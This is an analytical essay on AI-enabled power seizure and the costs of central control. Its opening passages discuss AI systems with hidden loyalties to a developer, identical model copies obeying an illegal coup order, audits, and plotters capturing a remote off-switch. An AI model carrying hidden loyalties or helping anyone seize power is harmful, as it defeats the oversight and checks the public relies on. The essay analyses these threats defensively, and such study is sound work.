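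Copies of the same model are also more likely than human officers to make the same decision about whether to refuse an order. Suppose an order has a 90% chance of persuading any one officer that a coup is legal. If a hundred officers judge it independently, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If the order has a 90% chance of persuading a model, and a hundred robots run identical copies of that model under the same conditions, there is a 90% chance that none of them refuses. The real difference is smaller because human officers do not judge entirely independently, and armies could reduce the danger by using models with different training.

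Requiring several people's approval would let humans refuse orders again, and Forethought describes two ways to arrange this. Different officers could control different groups of weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large force could act as one, but only after several people had approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. A plotter would again have to persuade others, each of whom would be unsure what the rest would do.

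The protection depends on who chooses the officials. If five officials must approve, and each has a 30% chance of going along with an illegal order, all five will do so about once in 400 attempts. If the ruler fills the posts with supporters who each have a 95% chance of going along, the order passes 77% of the time. The ruler can also argue, perhaps correctly, that collecting five signatures takes too long in a war. Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that works independently of the AI's judgement. This would let a human stop a coup after it had begun, but plotters who captured the switch could use it to disarm the defenders.

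Audits can give people a reason to refuse an AI system, but not the power to refuse it. An auditor who finds a hidden loyalty can warn an army not to buy the system, but the warning matters only if the army, or somebody who can overrule it, listens. Forethought recommends giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. But Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that US government lawyers, in a July 2026 court hearing, called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would evaluate hardware.

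Official policy has not made auditors very independent. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and provides no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A board can restrain a chief executive if it is independent and well informed, but it offers no protection when both want the same thing.

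Buying from several suppliers protects well against hidden loyalties, because one compromised supplier would then control only part of the armed forces. In the example of the ten units, this protection works only if that part is smaller than two units. Forethought warns, however, that several arms manufacturers could all use models from the same AI developer to design their weapons, and that developer might then compromise all of them. Even separate AI developers rely on much of the same hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This concentration gives a government a few companies through which to press a developer that refuses to cooperate, though it does not make one developer's models loyal to another.

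Having several suppliers can also make it easier for a government to get around one supplier's refusal, as a dispute in 2026 showed. Anthropic would not remove limits that prevented the US military from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain, a decision that Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business. Fortune reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action.

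The courts have since disagreed about how far the government may go. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The ruling still left the military free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted the defence secretary's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

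Armies need equipment that works when they use it, and a company that could veto military operations would have considerable power. But Forethought's safeguards require AI that sometimes refuses. Forethought also relies on a government being unable to change a supplier's terms of service by itself. In this case the government did not need to change them, because it could penalise the company and buy elsewhere. For refusal to restrain a government that can choose between suppliers, all suppliers would have to apply the same limits, which probably means putting those limits in legislation.

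Legislation would constrain company heads and officers more than heads of government, who often influence both the laws and how officials enforce them. If the November estimates are roughly right, most of the risk comes from heads of government, against whom the safeguards are weakest. 80,000 Hours adds that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for government officials to seize power. Forethought argues, however, that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even safeguards that can be removed could prevent many attempts. It also thinks that powerful people share an interest in preventing anyone from gaining control while they do not know which of them might do so. That interest is strongest now and will weaken as the likely winner becomes clearer.

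None of these measures would do much to preserve workers' and taxpayers' influence over the state. An AI system that obeyed the law, passed every audit and came from one of five independent suppliers could still legally replace every striking worker. To keep their influence, people would need something else the state could not easily do without, or political rights that others were still able and willing to enforce.

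## What central control costs compared with delegation

An agent whose machines will carry out any order still has to decide which orders to give. The factories, ministries and armies its rivals ran depended on thousands of daily decisions by people who knew those institutions well. If the agent makes these decisions worse than its rivals did, the lost output is part of its holding cost. In the starting case of the opening calculation, sole control was worth 100 a year before costs, and seizing it was worthwhile only if the holding cost stayed below 30. An agent that lost a third of that value through bad decisions would do better to share power, even if it spent nothing on police.

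### Knowledge that is hard to pass upward

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could get that information. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine, a worker with an unused skill, or spare stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper can make a living from knowing which steamers will sail half empty.

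This knowledge is scattered among many people, goes out of date quickly and does not fit into statistics. An official compiling statistics has to count things that differ in location or quality as the same, and those differences may matter to a decision. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought he could learn it from prices with little effort. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Firms that use tin economise on it or switch to substitutes, and the makers of substitutes expand, although hardly any of them know what happened at the mine.

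Removing rivals makes local knowledge and prices harder to obtain. Hayek wrote that people's local knowledge is useful only if they make the decisions themselves or actively cooperate with whoever does. A dispossessed merchant has little reason to tell the new owner which warehouses are full. Hayek also pointed out that even a single mind with all the facts would need to put a value on each scarce resource. Market prices depend on independent buyers and sellers, so an agent that owned everything would have to calculate those values itself.

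Hayek's argument does not show that people with local knowledge need independent power. A manager can decide how to use an idle machine even though someone else owns it and can dismiss the manager. The argument is therefore strong against direct control but weaker against delegation, if the delegates use what they know for the owner's benefit.

### Why organisations stop growing

Companies already practise central planning on a small scale. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets coordinate so well, and why one giant company does not produce everything. His answer, quoted in Williamson's *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988), was that a company has a role where it can organise transactions at less cost than the market. It reaches its limit when organising more transactions internally would no longer be cheaper. Williamson calls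 this insight a tautology, and it does not explain why internal costs should rise with size.

Williamson (1967) had offered an explanation two decades earlier, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. He started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Similarly, in a large organisation, reports go up and orders come down through several layers, and each layer changes something. The person at the top also has limited attention, and so knows less about each part as the organisation grows. Williamson called the result control loss, and argued that it occurs even if subordinates fully share their superiors' aims. Conflicting aims make it worse.

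Suppose each layer carries out a fraction a of what the layer above intended. After n handovers, aⁿ of the original intention survives. Let s be the number of subordinates per supervisor, v the value of what a worker would produce by doing exactly what the top intended, and c the cost of a worker, including a share of the supervisors' pay. In a slightly simplified version of Williamson's model, the company's profit is then

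sⁿ(v·aⁿ − c).

Adding another layer multiplies the workforce by s but reduces what each worker contributes. For illustration, the table assumes that each supervisor has ten subordinates and that v is 1.5 times c.

| Fraction carried out at each handover (a) | Surviving after five handovers | Most profitable number of handovers | Production workers at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 3 | 1,000 |
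| 0.95 | 77% | 7 | 10 million |
| 0.99 | 95% | 40 | 10⁴⁰ |

When a is 0.90, a fourth handover would cut each worker's contribution to 98% of the worker's cost, so the company stops at three. Halving the loss at each handover makes the best size ten thousand times larger. In the last row, fidelity is so high that control loss no longer limits size. No company could hire 10⁴⁰ workers or sell what they made, so the limit would have to come from something else, such as customers, the law or rivals.

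The difference is large enough to reverse the decision of the agent that wants to rule alone. With five handovers and *a* at 0.90, it would lose 41 of the 100 a year that sole control could yield, which is more than the 30 it can give up. With *a* at 0.99, it would lose 5 and have 25 of the 30 left for police and rewards.

The model assumes that nobody corrects errors, but organisations do, through inspections, audits and customer complaints. An independent check that catches nine errors in ten would raise *a* from 0.90 to 0.99, though the checkers need pay and information too. The economists Calvo and Wellisz objected that the limit depends on how supervision works, and disappears if employees cannot tell when someone is watching them. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) responds that later mathematical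 work refuted this. In any case, unpredictable supervision can stop people shirking, but it does not help an employee who has misunderstood the order.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated control loss over time, with an honest subordinate and a highly intelligent superior. The superior needs accurate information both to give good orders and to ask good questions. A slightly wrong picture leads to a slightly wrong question, which brings a less useful answer. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control stayed high for a while and then collapsed suddenly and permanently. In the other two, control collapsed only when the simulation ran longer.

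Their conclusion that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable is too strong, because no collapse occurred until they assumed that distortion grows more than proportionally as the superior's information gets worse. The mechanism is plausible, though, for a ruler who has removed every independent source of news. Williamson quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding, who thought that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to be operating "in purely imaginary worlds".

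### What happened when retailers centralised

Retailing offers a historical test, because shops depend on the kind of local knowledge Hayek described and head offices have since found ways to collect it. If retailers had stayed small because this knowledge was hard to pass upward, they should have grown as passing it upward became easier, and local managers should have lost some discretion.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes two US companies that used technology to direct their shops from headquarters. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies began using a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to favour, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters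 by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock and in what quantities.

| Measure of US retailing | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Market share of the four largest firms | Under 15% (1970s) | Over 40% (2025) |
| Share of spending at retailers with fewer than 100 employees | More than half (1982) | About a quarter (2017) |
| Share of sales and jobs in single-shop businesses | About half (1977) | About a third (2007) |

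Across industries, firms that invest more in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. The figures fit Williamson's model, but they are indirect evidence. Chains also gained from buying in bulk, and market shares measure who owns the shops, not who makes the decisions in them.

Even the most centralised retailer works inside a market. It can compare what different suppliers charge, and if it stocks the wrong goods, customers go elsewhere and headquarters sees sales fall. An agent that had absorbed all its rivals would have neither source of information. Walmart's success therefore shows that a head office can run thousands of shops, but it is much weaker evidence that one could run an economy.

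### What workers with the same aims would save

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, would remove most of the costs that stop companies growing. Many industries have economies of scale, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved, which limits how large companies get. If all the workers were AI systems that wanted what the chief executive wants, they wouldn't hide mistakes to win promotion or need to audit each other, and they could get honest answers from one another.

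Dai also expects gains from merging monopolies. Suppose a monopoly steelmaker supplies a monopoly carmaker, customers buy 100 − P cars at a price of P, and neither company has any other costs. The steelmaker earns the most by charging 50 for the steel in each car. The carmaker then charges 75 and sells 25 cars, and the two companies together earn 1,875. If they merged, the most profitable price for a car would be 50. They would sell 50 cars and earn 2,500, so both the owners and the customers would gain. Companies run by people often lose such gains to the internal costs of being so large.

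Dai sees no efficiency reason against having copies of one AGI control everything. Some countries might nationalise all their productive resources, put them under one AGI, perhaps one that obeys a supreme leader, and then outcompete countries that refused. But a country can survive falling behind economically, so the pressure to follow would have to come from military competition or from leaders unwilling to lose influence.

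More fundamentally, Dai's argument covers only the costs of conflicting aims, while Williamson's control loss occurs among people who all want the same thing. Employees of a large company may want it to succeed and still be unable to follow its plan because the plan is too big and complicated. Copies of one AI would still have to tell each other what they had learned, and specialised copies would differ in what they could do.

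The owner could avoid much of this by running each division almost as a separate company, with its own accounts, and intervening only where one division's choices affect another. This would keep the gains from merging the two monopolies, since the owner could tell the steel division to sell to the carmaking division at cost. But this is a form of delegation, and if a division has no competitors, the owner has little to compare its results with.

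AI might also reduce control loss directly. It can pass on a long report word for word, and it may be able to supervise far more subordinates than a person can. Orders to a million workers need six handovers if each supervisor has ten subordinates, but only two if each has a thousand. With a at 0.90, this change alone would raise the share of intentions that survives from 53% to 81%. This assumes that a supervisor understands a thousand subordinates as well as ten, which depends on how much information it can process.

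### When headquarters should own everything

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model both the difficulty of transferring local knowledge and the limits on what a centre can process. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Each of the three can put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each the average of what they add across all the orders in which the three could join the venture. Someone who owns a café could earn something without the others, so ownership increases that person's share and their incentive to make an effort.

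The result depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The second, α, is the fraction of a manager's contribution that the manager could still make without headquarters. Leaving out what is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them. The first is larger when

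λ > 1 + 3α.

Central ownership never weakens headquarters' incentive, so it produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If the managers could do half as well alone, joint direction would have to multiply the value of their effort by more than 2.5. If they could do nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

The answer changes if the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred. Headquarters could not use a café without its manager, so owning the café would give headquarters no extra incentive and would take one away from the manager. Total output is then higher if the managers own the cafés, which is a formal version of Hayek's argument. AI weakens this case for manager ownership by turning what managers know into data and model weights that a company can copy. Once the knowledge is transferable, the condition above applies again.

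For a larger organisation, let N be the number of managers and C the number of their cafés whose information headquarters can process. If the managers are alike, central ownership is more efficient when

λ > (N/C) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers who could each make a fifth of their contribution alone, the required gain from coordination falls steeply as headquarters becomes able to process more:

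| Cafés that headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Both formulas give sufficient conditions, so centralisation may be more efficient even where those conditions are not met. They also describe what is best for everyone in the model together, since the parties choose the owner cooperatively at the start. An agent that seizes control chooses for itself, so it may centralise an industry that would have produced more under local owners, as long as its own share is larger.

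In this model, the case for local ownership depends on people making less effort when they have no bargaining power. An AI manager might study the neighbourhood's tastes just as carefully without owning anything. Headquarters could then own every café and leave the decisions to local managers, even if those managers could never pass on what they knew. Knowledge would still be local, as Hayek argued, but it would no longer be a source of power for anyone except the owner.

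Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might remain local. Machine learning has trouble with rare situations for which there is little data. Signals take time to travel, so a drone that has to react within milliseconds, or a rover on Mars, must decide for itself. Laws may require a human decision, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot even where a machine would do as well. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking part of the economy if AI continues to improve, but add that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent times. The period just after a takeover would probably be turbulent, so central control could be at its greatest disadvantage when the new ruler's hold on power was least secure.

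### Cheaper trade as well as cheaper control

Coase's limit depends on the costs of organising work internally and of buying it from outside, and better technology can reduce both. Suppose a company does a job itself because that costs 10 and buying it costs 12. AI then cuts the internal cost to 5, but also makes it so easy to find a supplier, agree on terms and check the work that buying costs only 4. The company should now buy, although its internal costs have halved.

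The same ambiguity affects the transfer of knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that if AI also makes headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, local owners can acquire it, which may make decentralisation possible where it was not before. A small café with a good AI adviser might not need a franchise to tell it how to manage its stock. They still expect centralisation where the gains from coordination are large.

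Many companies and states grew as communication improved, and large organisations did not break up into networks of tiny firms. One likely reason is that outside contracts work best for jobs that both sides can describe in advance and check afterwards, while an employer can give staff a different task when plans change. AI could favour outside contracts by making results easier to verify, but it could also favour internal control by producing workers who accept any task.

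An agent deciding whether to remove its rivals faces a similar comparison. In the illustration at the beginning, cutting the holding cost from 30 to 10 a year made seizing control clearly better than sharing. But if the same technology made treaties easier to verify and trade easier to arrange, sharing would also become more valuable, and a rise in its value from 40 a year to about 54 would make the agent indifferent again. Easier internal control is therefore a reason to expect concentration only if dealing with independent partners does not become easier at a similar rate.

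### How teams of AI agents perform

Researchers have begun to measure these costs in teams of AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with matched computing budgets. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator divided up the work and combined the results. In the decentralised teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks.

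| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |

The task affected performance far more than whether the team was centrally controlled. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, while a centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see. On the sixth set, command-line tasks, centralised teams also did worse than single agents, at 28% against 34%.

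Because they had to coordinate, centralised teams needed 285% more turns than a single agent, and decentralised teams 263% more. Kim and colleagues also measured the extra work caused by coordination failures, setting a single agent at 1. Centralised teams scored 4.4, decentralised teams 7.8, and teams whose members never communicated 17.2. Orchestrators evidently catch many errors, but this hardly affected overall success rates, which were 46% for centralised teams and 48% for decentralised teams.

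Turns also increased faster than team size. In the formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, going from two agents to four multiplies the number of turns by about 2.8. This pattern comes from small teams of models released in 2025 or earlier, with an average of only 4,800 tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, so it may not hold for thousands of newer agents with large token budgets.

A second set of experiments bears more directly on Dai's argument. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents programming projects with twenty parts. Some teams received a fixed division of labour, and others had to organise themselves. The typical team with assigned tasks worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the typical self-organising team worked 0.88 times as fast. The median number of failed tests was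 4 with assigned tasks and 19 without.

Every team was made up of copies of one model working on the same project, so conflicting aims don't obviously explain these losses. The agents overwrote each other's files, started on parts before their dependencies were ready, and sent messages back and forth without completing anything. Aligned workers evidently still have substantial trouble coordinating, though better models or procedures may reduce it.

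The comparison also favours central control, because the researchers specified in advance how the twenty parts depended on each other and gave the teams with assigned tasks a ready-made division of labour. Hayek objected that nobody gives a planner this knowledge. Even with this advantage, agents in these teams waited longer for the slowest member, typically 2.6 seconds per round against 1.4, because a faster agent could not take over unfinished work. Under any form of organisation, if half of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, even an unlimited number of agents cannot finish it more than twice as fast as one.

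Some teams of agents coordinate well without anyone in charge. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) reports that AgentNet, which has no orchestrator, was more accurate than centralised teams on tests of mathematics, logic and the use of software functions. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes a compromise called LATTE, which has no central planner but in which the agents together maintain a shared map of the tasks and their dependencies and revise it as they work. If such methods work between agents with different owners, independent companies or states could get some of the benefits of coordination without merging.

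Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in teams doing web research. In all three families of models they tested, centralised teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. These results cover only one kind of task, but they suggest that a highly capable centre cannot make up for poor subordinates. A ruler who wants good results may therefore need able subordinates, who are also the people best placed to turn on the ruler.

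## Why rulers pay for loyalty with competence

An official who understands the army, the budget and the mood of the capital can govern well, but can also tell when the ruler is about to fall and whether a rival's offer is worth taking. A ruler may therefore prefer someone less competent, who would be too unsure of the outcome to risk treason. This loyalty–competence trade-off adds a political drawback to delegation, which already takes effort to pass on information and coordinate work.

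### A vizier's price

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) with the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. The vizier in that model does not want the throne but can help a plotter take it. A well-informed vizier can tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he knows when treason is likely to benefit him.

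Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a more general version, in which the adviser can be wrong both about a safe ruler and about a vulnerable one. Events happen in this order:

1. The ruler appoints an adviser of known competence θ, the probability that the adviser judges correctly whether the ruler is vulnerable. It runs from 0.5, no better than a coin toss, to 1.
2. A challenger appears. The ruler is vulnerable with probability q but cannot tell.
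3. The adviser forms a judgement and learns the reward, R, that the challenger would pay for help. The ruler does not know R.
4. The adviser reports to the ruler, truthfully or not, and the ruler decides whether to pay for precautions.
5. The ruler falls only if vulnerable and unprepared. A ruler who survives pays an honest adviser a wage, w, and inflicts a penalty, π, on one who lied. If the challenger wins, the adviser who lied gets R.

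An adviser who thinks the ruler is safe has no reason to lie. One who thinks the ruler is vulnerable can give a warning, after which the ruler takes precautions, survives and pays w. The alternative is to say that all is well. If x is the probability, in the adviser's eyes, that the ruler really is vulnerable, this lie earns R with probability x and the penalty otherwise. The adviser therefore betrays the ruler when xR − (1 − x)π > w, or

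R > w + (w + π)(1 − x)/x.

By Bayes' rule, (1 − x)/x equals (1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ). A more competent adviser is more confident in a warning, so x is higher and a smaller offer is enough.

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable in one challenge out of five, honesty brings a reward of 1, and failed treason brings a penalty of 9. Challengers' offers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so large offers are rarer than small ones.

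| How often the adviser judges correctly | Smallest offer that buys betrayal | Chance that the adviser hides a warning | Chance that the ruler falls | Chance that the ruler pays for precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.7 | 6% | 8.8% | 41% |
| 70% | 18.1 | 16% | 8.3% | 32% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 58% | 12.4% | 11% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 90% | 18.1% | 2% |

With no adviser and no precautions, the ruler would lose power in 20% of challenges, so an adviser who is always right is hardly safer than none. The safest of these four advisers is the one who is right 70% of the time.

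Precautions are a burden whether or not the danger is real, so a ruler does not always choose the safest adviser. The choice depends on how much worse off the ruler would be without power. If that loss is four times the burden of precautions, the ruler does best with the adviser who is right 90% of the time. If it is six times the burden, the ruler prefers the one who is right 70% of the time.

Weak rulers get less loyalty from every adviser. If the ruler is vulnerable in two challenges out of five, an offer of about 7 is enough to win over the 70% adviser, who now hides 48% of warnings instead of 16%. Even an adviser who only guessed would hide 20%. So Egorov and Sonin expect weak rulers to be the most willing to hire mediocre advisers.

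Harsher punishment has a limited effect, because only a ruler who survives can punish anyone. Doubling the penalty from 9 to 18 cuts the 90% adviser's rate of betrayal from 58% to 39%. It has no effect on an adviser who is always right, since that adviser lies only when the ruler is certain to fall. Raising that adviser's wage from 1 to 5 would still reduce betrayal from 90% to 61%. But a wage is worth its full value only if the ruler pays it at once or is sure to survive, so a pension of 10 from a ruler with a 60% chance of surviving is worth 6.

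Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains that rulers prefer incompetent staff because able staff have better prospects elsewhere. An able official can hope to serve the next ruler, and so loses less if the current one falls. Keeping advisers ignorant of plots would help with the problem in the first explanation, but the problem in this one would remain as long as able people had other prospects.

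### Repression and bad advice

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* places the adviser in a series of power struggles. After each one, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. Execution can delay the next challenge, because the challenger has to be a newcomer, who may take a while to appear. But it also gives the winner a reputation for killing opponents, and anyone who later overthrows a ruler with that reputation will not want to leave them alive.

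Repression therefore raises the stakes. Suppose that, in units of the burden of precautions, keeping power is worth 3, and losing it is a loss of 1 if the successor is merciful and 3 if not. A ruler who starts killing opponents raises the stakes from 4 (3 + 1) to 6 (3 + 3), and in the example above replaces the 90% adviser with the 70% one.

| Per challenge | 90% adviser | 70% adviser |
|---|---|---|
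| Ruler falls through betrayal | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Ruler falls through an honest mistake | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Ruler takes precautions against no real danger | 3% | 20% |

Egorov and Sonin describe the result, which they call "degenerate autocracy", as a growing risk of a fatal mistake. In the example, only the risk from honest mistakes grows, while the ruler's total chance of falling drops from 12.4% to 8.3%. A ruler in their model who has more at stake never chooses an adviser who makes a fall more likely. The damage occurs in decisions that don't threaten the ruler's survival or give anyone a motive for treason, because the same less competent advisers handle those too.

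The spiral can also continue from one ruler to the next. A ruler who expects to be killed on losing power, even after sparing rivals, gains nothing by sparing them, so there is always an equilibrium in which every winner kills the loser. An equilibrium without executions exists only under some conditions, and it becomes rarer as repression becomes more effective. In equilibria where rulers repress, more effective repression leads them to appoint less competent people.

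Egorov and Sonin's main example is the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most analysts had expected a bluff, based on Fearon's reasoning about the costs of war. By then, Putin had appointed as many as seven of his former bodyguards to high-level posts, and he ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the invasion. Egorov and Sonin also cite Saddam Hussein's attack on Kuwait and the Argentine junta's attack on the Falklands. Their model also accounts for Franco's Spain, which seems to be a counterexample. Franco brought in competent reformers two decades into his rule, but he did so after a steep fall in repression, as the model predicts.

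These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because Egorov and Sonin chose them for having ended badly. They concede that each decision had its defenders beforehand, and that the United States, a democracy, badly underestimated the cost of invading Iraq in 2003. Disasters late in a dictator's rule could also have another cause. Long-serving dictators tend to gather power into their own hands, so fewer people can block a bad idea, however able the advisers are. One study Egorov and Sonin cite used leaders' unexpected deaths to measure how much individual leaders matter, and found the most harmful effects where nobody constrained them. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to find out whether rulers appoint less able people after a wave of repression even when the formal limits on their power stay the same.

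### Who removes dictators

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on every authoritarian leader who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means. He could clearly establish what had happened in 303 of the 316 cases.

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
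| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik's "coup" covers removal by anyone inside the regime, including civilians, as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Insiders remain the largest group even if we exclude leaders who lasted less than a year. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or hereditary succession, so it shows how dictators are forced out but not how often that happens. It also doesn't show that the insiders who succeeded were the able ones.

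Some dictators escape this danger. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten to remove them, from established autocrats, who have taken so much power that their allies no longer pose a credible threat. Saddam Hussein was overthrown by a foreign army, Muammar Gaddafi was overthrown in an uprising, and Stalin died of a stroke, but none of them was removed by his inner circle. A ruler becomes established through a series of small seizures of power. His allies would have to rebel to stop each one, but they are not sure a rebellion would succeed, and each seizure leaves them weaker. Svolik expects this to happen rarely but regularly, because most rulers who try it face a rebellion along the way.

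### When the subordinate wants the throne

The adviser in Egorov and Sonin's models sells the ruler to someone else, but a subordinate can also take the ruler's place himself, as Brezhnev took Khrushchev's. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja have been working on a model of this more direct danger, which borrows from the theory of how firms motivate staff when no court will enforce their promises. An employee cheated by a firm can resign. But as Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) point out in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, a minister who quits may face prison or death, so the only real alternative to serving a dictator may be a coup. The ruler therefore has to make serving worth at least as much to the minister as attempting a coup.

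In a simplified example, the throne is worth 100 to whoever holds it, and a failed coup is worth nothing to the plotter. The ruler has to offer at least 20 to an ordinary minister, who would win a coup 20% of the time, to keep them loyal, and at least 60 to an able minister, who would win 60% of the time.

| | Ordinary minister | Able minister |
|---|---|---|
| What the minister adds for the ruler | 30 | 55 |
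| Ruler's gain from hiring, throne worth 100 | 10 | −5 |
| Ruler's gain from hiring, throne worth 200 | −10 | −65 |
| Ruler's gain from hiring, throne worth 100 and coups half as likely to succeed | 20 | 25 |

In the first case the ruler hires the ordinary minister. Gehlbach calls this the Molotov Principle, after Stalin's right-hand man, who was competent but less able than Trotsky. If holding power is worth more, for instance because the country has oil, the ruler does better without a minister. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular deputy in eight years and often served as his own defence minister. A ruler who is hard to overthrow can risk appointing the able minister, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president. Gehlbach considers such partnerships exceptions.

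In the full model, which follows these relationships over time, able ministers are an even greater risk to the ruler. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent agents are also better at preventing coups once they have seized power. They would expect to keep the throne for longer, so the throne is worth more to them.

An agent that had removed all its rivals would resemble both Atatürk and Amin. Its lead in capability would make it hard to overthrow, so it could employ able people without offering them large rewards for loyalty. But the throne would be worth far more than any before it, and the rewards needed to keep subordinates loyal rise with its value. In the example, a throne ten times as valuable would cancel the advantage of being ten times as hard to overthrow. The calculation would change if the subordinates did not want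 the throne, which is the main reason AI subordinates would appeal to a ruler.

### Armies strong enough to depose the ruler

Rulers face the same problem with soldiers, because an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose them. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They usually concluded that rulers keep their armies weak until a serious outside threat appears, and then accept the risk of a coup in return for protection.

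McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think this logic is flawed. Officers who overthrow the government inherit its enemies, so the stronger the enemy, the less they gain from a coup. An outside threat therefore makes officers more loyal. The danger in their model comes from uncertainty about the threat, because a ruler who thinks the enemy is stronger than the officers think it is will overestimate their loyalty.

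Some evidence supports this view. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) used event history models, which estimate how the chance of an event changes over time, and found that the risk of a coup declines during long wars between states. They argue that such wars close off many of the ways officers plot.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can be disloyal without staging a coup, by staying in barracks while a crowd or a rebel army overthrows the ruler. In his account, dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to save the old regime.

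Suppose serving the current ruler is worth 10 to the officers, and fighting for the ruler and losing is worth nothing. A competent army would defeat an uprising 90% of the time, and an incompetent army 50% of the time. A moderate new government would keep the competent army but disband the incompetent one.

| | Value of fighting | Value of standing aside | What the army does | Ruler's chance of survival |
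|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent army, moderate opposition | 9 | 9.5 | Stands aside | 0% |
| Poor army, moderate opposition | 5 | 2 | Fights | 50% |
| Competent army, radical opposition | 9 | 0 | Fights | 90% |

A ruler is better off with a less competent army unless the opposition is so radical that it would destroy the officers too. Paine concludes that only this kind of threat makes a competent army loyal, so rulers have reason to choose competence less often than the older theory implied.

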